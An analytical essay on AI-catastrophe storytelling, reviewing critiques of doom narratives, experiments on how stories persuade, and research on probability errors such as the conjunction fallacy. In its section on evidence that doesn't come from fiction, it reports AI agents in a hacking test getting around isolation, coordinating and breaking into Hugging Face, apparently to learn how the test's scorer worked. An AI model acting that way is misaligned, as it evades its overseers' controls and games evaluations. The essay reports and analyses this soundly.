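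The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the next year he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that made real ones possible. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, records a version of the fallacy. Two speakers argue that a century of fiction about robot takeovers has taught the public to fear AI, and that this fear is therefore cultural "rather than" rational. But a fear can come from films and still be justified. A belief based only on a film is unsupported, as Yudkowsky argued, but it may still be true.

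Heffernan is more convincing about what literal readers miss. Much of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" in the early 1920s, is about factory owners who want the cheapest possible labour and promise that nobody will be poor. They grow rich while workers lose their jobs, and governments use the robots as soldiers. A writer who borrows only the play's robot rebellion leaves out the people whose decisions made it possible.

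### Charismatic threats

Some critics accept that the danger could be real. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) grant that superintelligence is possible and might come soon, but they object that Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, has "charisma", the sociologist Max Weber's word for a quality that makes people treat a leader as superhuman. Conservation has a similar problem, since people care much more about Siberian tigers than about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça think climate change lacks charisma, as the mole-rat does. The psychologist Elke Weber says people have a "finite pool of worry", and if she is right, people who worry more about Skynet will worry less about the climate.

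Agar and Vilaça distinguish two reasons people might come to worry more about a threat. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the threat, and an extrinsic cause is anything else, such as a well-acted drama. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a mutated *Cordyceps* fungus infects people and destroys civilisation. No real *Cordyceps* fungus infects mammals, so the series gives viewers no good reason to worry more, whereas a scientific paper documenting infections in mice would.

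This distinction avoids the genetic fallacy, because someone can recognise a film's influence and then look for evidence. But it doesn't show that people worry too much about AI. To show that, Agar and Vilaça would have to estimate how much worry AI deserves, and they say they offer no such analysis. If a threat deserves 10 percent of our worry and gets 2 percent, a film that triples its share to 6 percent still leaves it with too little. Their paper includes a similar example, suggested by a referee. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows a sudden ice age that climate scientists don't take seriously, yet it may have brought concern about the climate closer to the right level.

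Their complaint about the choice of plots is stronger. They think Hollywood has made people everywhere imagine the same few disasters, so they suggest collecting ideas about extinction from many cultures before deciding which threats to prepare for. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. This could be true even if AI is very dangerous, because writers may have described the wrong way for it to cause a disaster.

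### Who gains from the warning

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, is much more hostile. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), he calls speculation about AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". He points out that leading AI companies warn about artificial general intelligence and then argue that only companies with strong internal controls should have a licence to build it, meaning companies like themselves. He also says that most scholars of existential risk are white men from wealthy Western countries, and that they pay too little attention to people who are already in danger. He argues that nobody can define intelligence well enough to measure how close AI is to surpassing us, and that a takeover would be unique, so forecasters have no past cases to compare it with.

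Some of Grba's evidence concerns people's character, such as a racist email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 and the fraud committed by Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and prominent effective altruist (a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible). These are good reasons to be careful about giving someone money or influence, but they are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

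His argument about commercial interests is more relevant, though those interests are mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test powerful models for catastrophic risks and could have made them liable for harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* makes a more careful argument than Grba's. It says that licences and expensive safety rules may favour established companies, depending on how governments design them.

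The lack of past cases is as much a problem for anyone who confidently rules out a takeover as for anyone who confidently predicts one. Grba also says there is no reason to think that software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require that. He thinks an AI could seek power as a means, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.

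Grba does find one version of the danger plausible, in which engineers irreversibly hand critical tasks to AI systems they can't control. He complains that Stuart Russell, who warns about this, overlooks how companies and governments already rely on flawed systems. This criticism is useful because it directs attention to the people who hand over control.

### What the academic papers leave out

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, 81 remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

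Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI and people as rivals and take success in games or exams as a sign of general ability. A considerable share connect loss of control with consciousness, sentience or similar states, often without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Others give precise dates or probabilities. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another that a particular kind of AI agent could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the writers look like experts on something nobody can calculate.

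Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI depends. One exception is by the philosopher Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and resource shortages would slow AI's growth. Another compares uncontrolled AI to the market economy, which already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, return on capital.

Bareis and his co-authors propose that readers spend less time on how bad the worst outcome would be and more on the present conditions that would have to lead to it. Their test is a list of questions, which include:

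- Does the case for rapid progress depend on games and benchmarks?
- Does the author switch from today's AI to general AI without explaining how one becomes the other?
- Does the author present the risk as something that can be calculated?
- Who owns the technology, and what resources and rules does it depend on?
- Who is speaking, and what do they gain from the attention?

AI 2027 gets a mixed result. Its timeline model relied heavily on benchmarks, and Marcus complained that it did not explain how each AI led to the next. But it covers chips, electricity, company revenue and the rivalry between governments in detail. It also gives its authors' names and backgrounds, so readers can ask about their interests.

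That result points to a weakness in the review, which covered only papers in academic journals. AI 2027 came out after the search, but it would have been excluded anyway because it was not published in a journal. Bareis and his co-authors recognise that much of the debate takes place in books, blogs and reports, so their finding about missing institutions may not hold for the whole genre. They also mostly use phrases such as "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, which makes it hard to tell how common each fault is.

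They conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" and not plausible enough for policymakers to prioritise. But a danger can be real even if the arguments for it are bad. They also misjudge some of the politics when they say that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen dismissed the fear as a moral panic in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

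### Do the stories distract people from present harms?

Even an accurate warning could do harm if it took attention away from something more urgent. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance and disinformation.

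*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics blame this talk for several developments, such as growing hype and investment in AI. For each one, they have to show that it happened, that the talk caused it, and that it drew attention from present harms. The causal claim fails for investment, because the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves are a more plausible source of distraction. According to the paper, talk of existential risk could still distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms.

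Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 British participants in the second study. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

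As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The P-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

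| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| 2 | Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If reading about extinction distracted people, the effects should be negative. Only the effect on the rating of impact in the second study is negative, and it narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. It did not recur in the larger third study, but that study had no British participants, so a difference between countries remains possible. Participants also rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, even after reading about them. This is a difficulty for Agar and Vilaça, because it suggests that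 Skynet's charisma has not made extinction the public's main worry about AI.

Some readers have concluded more than the study supports. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more cautious in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

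The experiment measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines. It did not test the effect of a novel, a film or years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every risk 9 out of 10, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the study leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether funders and regulators that took up existential risk then spent less on present harms than similar organisations that did not.

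### Evidence that doesn't come from fiction

In December 2025 *Humanity in the Age of AI* claimed that none of the developments that must precede an AI catastrophe had appeared. It named AI that improves itself and AI that strategically pursues the wrong goals, and argued that 60 years without either should make people more sceptical. The claim that neither had appeared was already too strong, because Uuk and colleagues found some evidence of strategic deception in experiments from before mid-2025. The 60 years are also weak evidence, since nobody should have expected a computer from 1965 to do either of these things.

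The claim became harder to defend in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although the test was supposed to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Unlike Butler's writing or *The Terminator*, the incident is direct evidence that AI agents can get around restrictions and work together on something nobody authorised.

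The incident doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow, or that agents could keep control of computers once people tried to remove them. METR thought the main aim of the attack was to find out how the test's scorer worked, a much more limited aim than taking over a government. The critics' questions about institutions also apply to this real case, because the break-in began in a company's own test. To explain it, investigators have to ask who designed the test, who was watching and why the agents could reach one another.

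## Do such stories change what readers believe?

Few people will read METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, and advocates of storytelling hope to reach the rest with films, novels and scenarios. Psychologists and political scientists have often tested whether stories change minds, mostly using stories about health or prejudice. A few recent studies come closer to AI risk, but none tested a novel or film about it.

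### How much stories persuade in general

In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined the results of many studies that compared people who had been exposed to a story with people who hadn't. They found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and holding beliefs that agree with it, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one. If you picked one person from each group at random, a correlation of that size means the person exposed to the story would hold the belief closer to it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the story had no effect. The correlations for attitudes and intentions were about the same. The correlation for behaviour was 0.23, but it came from only five comparisons with 978 people.

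*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 newer experiments on film, television or radio, with 24,380 participants in total. In the 63 experiments that compared a story with nothing or with something unrelated, audiences moved towards the story by 0.32 standard deviations in their beliefs, 0.28 in their attitudes and 0.21 in their behaviour. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. A shift of 0.32, which is close to Braddock and Dillard's result, would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 62 percent of it.

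The effect was about three times as large in laboratories (0.32) as in field experiments (0.11), where people watched or listened in more ordinary conditions, and the field estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Someone reading AI 2027 at home can close the tab, which a student in a laboratory is much less likely to do. Only four studies measured how important people thought an issue was, which campaigners care about a great deal, and their combined result was unclear.

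Even if stories persuade, a plain argument might persuade just as well. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between a story and a non-narrative message with the same content. On average, the story did better by 0.23 standard deviations, but the plausible range was −0.13 to 0.60, and the difference for beliefs alone was only 0.01. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, got a more precise estimate from 14 studies, nearly all on health. Immediately after exposure, stories had an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations overall but almost none (0.02) for beliefs. The advantage was larger for attitudes and intentions.

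*The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, suggests that statistics tend to affect beliefs more because both have to do mainly with thinking, while stories tend to affect intentions more because both have more to do with feeling. A story about AI may therefore be no better than an essay at convincing readers that a takeover could happen, but somewhat better at making them want to do something about it.

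Most AI scenarios are written, and the evidence on written stories is mixed. Shen, Sheer and Li's *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (2015) combined 25 studies and found a correlation of only 0.06 between narrative and persuasion overall, with no significant effect for printed stories. But in the studies that Oschatz and Marker combined, printed stories did at least as well as recorded ones when each was compared with plain messages.

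A story's main advantage may be that more people are willing to read or watch it. In several of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed, people enjoyed a story more than a factual message on the same subject. But the experimenters chose what everyone watched, so they could not show whether a story attracts people who would avoid a lecture. If an essay with 10,000 readers and a story with 200,000 each convince 5 percent of them, the essay convinces 500 people and the story 10,000. Lifland is claiming this kind of advantage when he says that people will read a scenario to the end.

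### Whether the effect lasts

A story might also influence beliefs more after readers have forgotten where an idea came from. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested this on 81 people in Cologne. Most of them read "The Kidnapping", a 19-page story whose characters mention 16 claims in passing. Eight claims were true and eight were false, and a second version of the story reversed each one. For example, exercise strengthens the heart and lungs in one version and weakens them in the other. A control group read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their agreement with statements about these claims immediately after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later.

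People who read a false claim agreed less with the correct statement than the control group did, by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately after reading and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Reading true claims made no clear difference. People who enjoy careful thinking were no less affected by the false claims than anyone else.

Appel and Richter explain the growth as a "sleeper effect". Readers partly discount a claim at first because they remember it came from a story, but later they forget the source and keep the claim. False claims also made readers less certain of their answers at first, but their certainty was close to normal after two weeks. Someone who reads AI 2027 could remember the claim that China stole an American company's best model a year later, but forget that it came from a scenario.

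The evidence that the effect grew is weaker than the title suggests. Different people answered at the two times, and given the reported margins of error, chance could explain the difference between 0.34 and 0.61. The significant result came from a test that compared false and true claims together. Appel and Richter also did not check whether readers had forgotten the source.

Later research does not show that effects usually grow over time. In the studies that Oschatz and Marker combined, stories had an advantage over plain messages of 0.14 standard deviations at the start and 0.16 an average of about two months later. They think the effects of both kinds of message probably fade at the same rate. Rahmani and colleagues found similar average effects in immediate and delayed measurements, but these often came from different experiments. Almost all the experiments that followed effects over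 time found a decline, and these are better evidence because the story and the audience stayed the same.

### Climate fiction

Climate fiction is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe stories than a film about cancer screening is, because it also depicts a disaster that could affect a whole society. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) ran the first experiment on both the immediate and delayed effects of climate fiction. They used two short stories, which Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* describes as very different. One of them, "The Tamarisk Hunter", is set in a dystopian future.

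Lit Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* describes an experiment in which participants read one of two climate stories, while a control group read an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace. Readers of either climate story became more worried that climate change would harm them and future generations, gave it a higher priority, and expected it to bring more droughts, poverty and refugees. The effects were small to medium. When the researchers tested the same people a month later, the effects had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant.

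This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one short story will turn a reader into a long-term supporter. The stories could still have had a lasting effect too small to detect, and the result doesn't show what would happen after a long novel or several stories over a year.

In an earlier survey, Matthew Schneider-Mayerson consulted 161 readers of 19 works they had chosen to read, and some described seeing the characters as their own descendants (Colby News, *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*). Many also came to associate climate change with intensely negative emotions, which he thought could put people off (Schneider-Mayerson, 2018, *The Influence of Climate Fiction*). He found that greater awareness was only as useful as the advice about effective action that readers had met elsewhere. This may be a bigger problem for AI stories, because a frightened reader of a climate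 novel can insulate her house but has no equally obvious way to make a superintelligence safer.

People who choose a climate novel are probably worried already, so the survey can't show how much the books changed them.

### Experts and newcomers on AI risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave a vivid AI scenario to people who know the technology well. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Each participant received one of four readings at random:

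- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell sets out his fears about AI;
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that concentrates on other technologies;
- a vivid scenario of the near future from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as a baseline.

Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Only 87 continued past the reading. Their concern rose slightly on average, but the change was not statistically significant. The scenario did not clearly do better or worse than the other texts. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which resembles Marcus's objection to AI 2027.

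Field takes the similar responses as a sign that experts hold firm and coherent views about AI, but the sample was too small to show this. The 87 people were split among four readings, so each group had about 22 members. A simple comparison of two groups that size will usually miss differences below about 0.6 standard deviations, which is more than twice the average effect of a story in the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues. Asking the same people before and after they read makes the test more sensitive, but probably not sensitive enough.

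Field also noticed that the least worried experts tended to know the least about AI safety research. Of all participants, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's point that power is useful for almost any goal. Field therefore recommends that people communicating the risk start by explaining the basic concepts. This is reasonable advice, but people who are already worried may read more about the subject, so the pattern doesn't show that explanations change minds.

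A public event at Harvard in March 2026 produced a clearer change. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event.

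The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. Of the people counted, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
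|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The result for the experts comes from just two people who lowered their estimates. The pattern among the other groups is more convincing, and it makes sense that people learn less from arguments they have heard before.

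The event had no control group, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being in a room with a persuasive speaker and answering the same questions twice. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to report a higher risk, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was also unusual, with an average estimate of about 50 percent before the talk, compared with a median of 5 percent on a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book and helped write the study, so independent researchers should repeat it.

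Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident in their estimates, especially those who changed them. They interpret this as a sign of real learning, but people can also become more confident after hearing a persuasive case for something false. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but the newcomers' were higher afterwards. The newcomers' estimates may have become less accurate, if the experts' judgment was better, or more accurate, if familiarity had made the experts complacent.

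The Harvard audience heard a talk and a discussion, not a story. Hoes and Gilardi did randomly assign participants when they tested messages about existential risk, but those messages were headlines.

### Writing yourself into a disaster

A reader may accept that a disaster is possible and still feel that it has nothing to do with her. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to change this by having people write about the disaster happening to them. The program first asks the writer about her circumstances and uses her answers to write the opening of a story. It then predicts how the disaster would affect her and prepares a plot. As she continues the story, the program suggests the next few words whenever she pauses, and she can accept or ignore them.

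Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two experiments, neither about AI catastrophe. The first was on science funding and had 1,007 American participants. One group used the program to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second was on satellite security and had 894 participants. One group used the program to write about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Each experiment also had two control groups. One read an expert's story on the same issue, and the other used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

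The table shows how much further the co-writers moved than each control group, in standard deviations. "Closeness" means how concrete the issue felt to participants and how relevant it felt to their own lives.

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
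| Policy attitudes, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Co-writing made both issues feel closer, but it clearly changed policy attitudes only on satellites. Subtracting one comparison from the other suggests that just reading the expert's story made the issues feel about 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations closer than unrelated writing did, but changed policy attitudes by only about −0.06 and 0.13. This is discouraging for ordinary catastrophe fiction, which people read but don't help write, because it may make a danger feel close without changing readers' minds about what governments should do.

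Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. The program also tended to affect people more if they knew less about the issue, just as the newcomers at Harvard changed their views most. If this explanation is right, stories about AI may change fewer minds as the subject becomes more familiar. But the two experiments differed in other ways, including in their policy questions, so the explanation is uncertain.

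Detail helped some participants and put others off. In the satellite study, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some writers also became so absorbed in their own difficulties that they stopped thinking about policy. A reader of an AI takeover story could similarly think only about how her family would survive, and not about who should be allowed to train a powerful model.

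The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the writing, so nobody knows whether the changes would last a month. They also warn that someone could use the same method to make an invented risk feel close.

### Whether readers end up closer to the truth

These studies answer different questions, and it is easy to expect too much of any one of them.

| Design | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
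|---|---|---|---|
| People read a story or an unrelated text, chosen at random, and answer again later | Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues | Whether the story caused a change and how long it lasted | Whether an argument would have worked as well |
| People receive a story or a plain message | Studies combined by Oschatz and Marker | Whether the story persuades more | Which one people would choose to read |
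| People read a story with true and false claims in it | Appel and Richter | Whether readers pick up false beliefs | Whether this happens with claims about AI |
| Experts receive different AI readings at random | Field | Whether one reading has a much larger effect than another | Small and moderate effects, because few people took part |
| One audience answers before and after an event | Kestin and Soares | That people's answers changed | What caused the change |
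| People co-write a personal story, read a fixed one or write about something else | Ashkinaze and colleagues | Whether co-writing makes an issue feel closer and changes attitudes | Whether it works for AI catastrophe, and for how long |
| Readers describe books they chose | Schneider-Mayerson | How readers understand their own reactions | Whether the books changed them |

None of the AI studies compares a story about catastrophe with an argument that makes the same claims, and none shows that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. When the median answer at Harvard rose from around 50 percent to around 70, the audience moved closer to the truth if the real risk is 90 percent, but further from it if the real risk is 10 percent. Appel and Richter's participants moved toward false claims.

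Researchers could measure how accurate readers' beliefs are by asking them to forecast events that will soon be settled. They could give one group part of a scenario that gives dates for its events, a second group an essay with the same claims and reasons, and a third group an unrelated text. Everyone would say how worried they were and make forecasts, such as a company's revenue at the end of the year, immediately after reading and again a month later. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers would check which group had forecast best.

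Such a trial could show that a story persuaded readers and made their forecasts less accurate. For example, AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about ten points too high. A reader who had expected 75 percent and changed her forecast to 85 after reading the scenario would have moved further from the truth.

The trial would need about 800 people in each group, compared with about 300 in each of the As-If Machine experiments, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an advantage of 0.14 standard deviations for the story over the essay. It would show whether a scenario helps people forecast things that can be checked, such as revenue, but good forecasts about revenue would not show that readers were right about extinction.

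## Does vivid detail distort judgements of probability?

After reading AI 2027, someone may think an AI takeover is more likely. She may have learned something, such as how a misaligned AI could influence the design of its successors. But the takeover may also seem more likely simply because she spent an hour picturing it. Psychologists have studied this second effect since the 1970s and found that detail can raise people's estimates of probability even when it should lower them.

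### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. By the conjunction rule, two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, but the second group's average estimate was more than three times the first group's (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*).

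The forecasters also judged a fall in oil consumption, and 245 students judged a flood. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high answers.

| Outcome in 1983 | Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47%, with an invasion of Poland |
| 30 percent fall in American oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
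| Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1%, caused by an earthquake in California |

Tversky and Kahneman think people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge how likely both are. A break in relations would be quite likely after an invasion of Poland, and that probability raises people's estimate that both will happen. Mentioning the cause raised estimates less in the oil example, perhaps because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption thinks of high prices anyway.

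A motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, 171 students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked the likelihood of several possible findings. When the list included that he had killed an employee, 23 percent of students ranked this above his being a drug addict. When it instead included that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 percent did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself and isn't obvious. The theft of OpenBrain's model in AI 2027 meets all three conditions, because it explains why the committee is afraid to slow down, is believable, and would not have occurred to many readers. If AI stories affect readers in the same way, the theft will make the takeover seem more likely, although a takeover that requires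 a theft is less likely than a takeover of any kind.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could badly mislead people who relied mainly on them to estimate probabilities.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

Tversky and Kahneman's most famous example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Critics, including the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig, replied that in everyday speech "probable" can mean "plausible". The feminist bank teller is the more plausible character. Similarly, someone who calls AI 2027 "probable" may mean only that its events fit together, in which case she hasn't made a mistake about probability.

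Tversky and Kahneman ran one experiment without using the word "probability". They asked students to bet on which sequence would appear in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence is the better bet, because it appears whenever the longer one does. But the longer one has a larger share of greens, which makes it look more typical of a mostly green die. Among 125 students who played for a real prize of $25, 65 percent chose the longer sequence. When the researchers showed 88 other students the arguments for both choices, 76 percent picked the correct argument, so most people can see the rule once someone states it.

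It is also unlikely that the forecasters in Istanbul read "probable" as "plausible", because they answered on a percentage scale.

People may also misunderstand the word "and". Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65 percent of the students made the error of giving a higher figure for the second question. They might have thought it asked how common heart attacks were among men over 55. But when the researchers asked a different group that question, the average answer was 59 percent, while the students who made the error had given an average of 45 percent for the second question. So they had not simply answered the question about men over 55, though it may have influenced them.

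Gigerenzer also argued that many such biases disappear when people think in frequencies rather than probabilities, as Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support this claim. When they gave the heart-attack problem to new groups of students in different forms, the error became much less common.

| Form of the question | Students who made the error |
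|---|---|
| Percentages of the men surveyed | 65% |
| Percentages, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, after also estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Kahneman and Hertwig later ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the results in 2001. The error persisted in some versions of the questions that used frequencies and disappeared in others. The error seems to be real, but it depends heavily on how the question is asked. Tversky and Kahneman also said they had designed their problems to produce it, so their percentages do not show how often people make it in ordinary life.

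The objection that seems to me strongest for scenarios came from a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, who argued that a detail can remind forecasters of a danger they had overlooked. If mentioning an invasion of Poland did this for the forecasters in Istanbul, 0.14 percent was too low, and 0.47 percent may have been closer to the truth. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. Tversky and Kahneman themselves allow that people may underestimate events that don't fit a good story, as well as overestimate those that do.

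### Imagining that something happens

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even when no cause is given. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, conducted with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 presidential election, those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a championship football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict a major bowl invitation, but the two groups predicted similar win-loss records. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no difference in either experiment.

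Carroll attributed these results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The football result suggests the effect has limits. A record of wins and losses may be harder to picture than a bowl game, or students may have had firmer knowledge to rely on.

In 1982 Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter extended the idea to people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. Imagining also affected behaviour, since homeowners asked to imagine enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance.

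Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and proposed a different explanation. To imagine or explain something, a person temporarily assumes that it is true and asks how well it accounts for what she knows. She then finds it hard to drop the assumption. If he is right, any task that requires people to assume a possibility is true will make them more confident in it.

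This distortion is a problem for scenario scrutiny, in which someone who already favours a policy writes a story where it succeeds. Writing the story may expose a flaw in the policy, but if she finishes it, she will probably be more confident in the policy than the story justifies.

### When the parts add up to more than the whole

A scenario like AI 2027 adds steps to a single route, while a collection of scenarios adds more routes to the same outcome. Support theory is mainly about the second case. In Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

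P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s, the support, measures how strong the evidence for a description seems. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities is called unpacking, and it usually increases support.

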